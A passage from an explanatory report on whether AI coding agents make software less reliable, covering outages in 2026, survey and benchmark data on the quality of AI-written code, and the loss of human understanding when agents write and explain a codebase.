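It is therefore reasonably clear that an AI tool contributed to at least one of the March incidents, but there is no public evidence that AI-assisted changes at Amazon fail more often than others. Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence of this, but provided no data for an independent analysis (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*).

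### The outages of November 2026

Many people also suspected AI in November 2026, when seven organizations had major outages within five days. Walker (2026) concludes in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages probably weren't connected. The best-known one grounded every departing flight in the United States for several hours, and officials finally blamed newly installed fiber-optic cable, according to Hanna and Muldowney's *Why is Everything Breaking?* The July bug caused Microsoft's outage.

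AI does seem to have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency traced their outages to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes technical teams rushing to fix such flaws and sometimes breaking their systems. These teams face a hard choice, because releasing a fix slowly in stages leaves the flaw open to attackers for longer.

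### Measured failure rates

Individual incidents can't show how often AI-written code fails. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code. That figure counts organizations rather than changes, so a company with one such outage in 100,000 changes counts the same as a company with one a week. It also comes with no comparison to code written by people.

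DORA, a Google research program that surveys software professionals every year, estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in the stability of releases and a 1.5% fall in the amount of work delivered. It measures instability by combining the share of releases that cause a failure with the share that are unplanned repairs. In 2025, AI adoption went with more work delivered, but still with less stability. These are associations between survey answers, and they come from before most teams used agents to review or merge code. DORA's Nathen Harvey describes AI as an "amplifier" of how well or badly an organization already works, according to InfoQ. On that view, a team with good tests and quick rollback would gain more from agents than a team without them.

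CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones, Nolan reports. CodeRabbit counted issues in the code, not failures in production. David Loker, a vice president at the company, told Nolan that companies can easily measure how much more code they produce but have trouble tracing what happens afterwards and why.

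### Code that agents extend again and again

Some damage builds up too slowly for any single change to reveal it. The invoice template and the payment reminders each had their own copy of the faulty pattern. If they had shared one date function, a single edit would have fixed both. A change that adds another copy can pass every test, even though it creates another place that a later repair can miss.

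*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but most of the increase disappeared within about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and a standard measure of complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high. The researchers also found that these increases helped to slow later work. Part of the rise may be due to the programs getting larger. The projects also adopted Cursor by early 2025, when models were far weaker.

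*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests the process more directly. Agents receive a task in stages and have to extend their own earlier code at each stage, much as in *FeatureArc*. The share of redundant or duplicated code rose during about nine runs in ten, and in about eight in ten, more of the program's complexity became concentrated in a few very complicated functions. Open-source projects written by people showed no such trend. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their first versions but did not stop the decline. However, the agents had no maintainer to reject a bad design, so the benchmark probably shows what happens when agents work without one.

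More code also means more to maintain. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* summarizes data from 2026 as showing about four times as much code but only a tenth more delivered value. If most of that code stays in the program, later agents and engineers will have to read it, test it and work around it.

Agents can also do the cleanup. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says Anthropic runs 20 to 30 agent routines every day to remove unused code, add tests and combine duplicates, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026). People often put off this work, so automating it could prevent much of the decay seen in the benchmark. But each cleanup is another merge that could break something. A routine might combine two functions that look alike but differ for a good reason, such as one that rounds refunds and one that rounds charges.

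### When nobody knows the whole program

In October 2026, Anthropic said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase and added that "we don't think anyone needs to" (quoted in claudenews, 2026, *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*). The program had more than half a million lines in March. Reading it once, at a hypothetical 500 lines an hour, would take one person about six months of full-time work, and much of the code would have changed by then.

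Incomplete knowledge is normal in large software projects, as claudenews acknowledges. Usually, though, at least the person who wrote each part has understood it. In an agent-only pipeline, there may be parts that no person has ever understood. Wang et al. say in Anthropic's post that code review serves both to find faults and to build a shared understanding of the code. Reviewing agents can take over much of the fault-finding without giving people any of that understanding.

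People notice the loss when something breaks. mabl, which sells testing tools, warns in *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026) that the person who owns the code then "has nothing in their head to debug from". Suppose the billing company's refunds stop at midnight. An engineer who wrote the refund code may remember that it waits for a daily file from the bank. An owner who only asked for the feature has to find this out during the outage, and may not know whether a proposed repair is safe.

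Anthropic's reply is that people can ask Claude. In *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, describes asking Claude first instead of looking for a change's author. An agent can search the whole codebase and its history in minutes, while people forget what they wrote or leave the company. Fung says that new engineers on the team now ship code within their first week. But the team still wants human experts to review security-sensitive code.

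claudenews objects that if Claude both writes the code and explains it, the team needs a good way to detect when Claude is confidently wrong. The evidence on shared mistakes supports this worry. A model that misread the bank's file format when it wrote the refund code might misread it again when asked why refunds have stopped. A company that depends on an outside model for explanations also needs that model to be available during the outage.

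Human understanding has limits too. Woodruff argues that people designed, reviewed and tested the software behind the November outages in the traditional way, and Microsoft's engineers still missed the gateway bug for three months. The useful question is therefore whether an engineer with an agent repairs failures faster or more safely than one who remembers some of the code, and there seems to be little direct evidence on this.

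A team can check many of an agent's explanations without understanding the whole program. If the agent says that refunds stopped because the bank's file arrived late, an engineer can look up when the file arrived, then run a test copy of the program with a late file and see whether the refunds stop. The reason for a design choice is harder to check. An agent can show that the program waits until 2 a.m. before it sends refunds, but if nobody recorded why, it can only guess whether the bank requires the delay or an earlier agent chose it arbitrarily.
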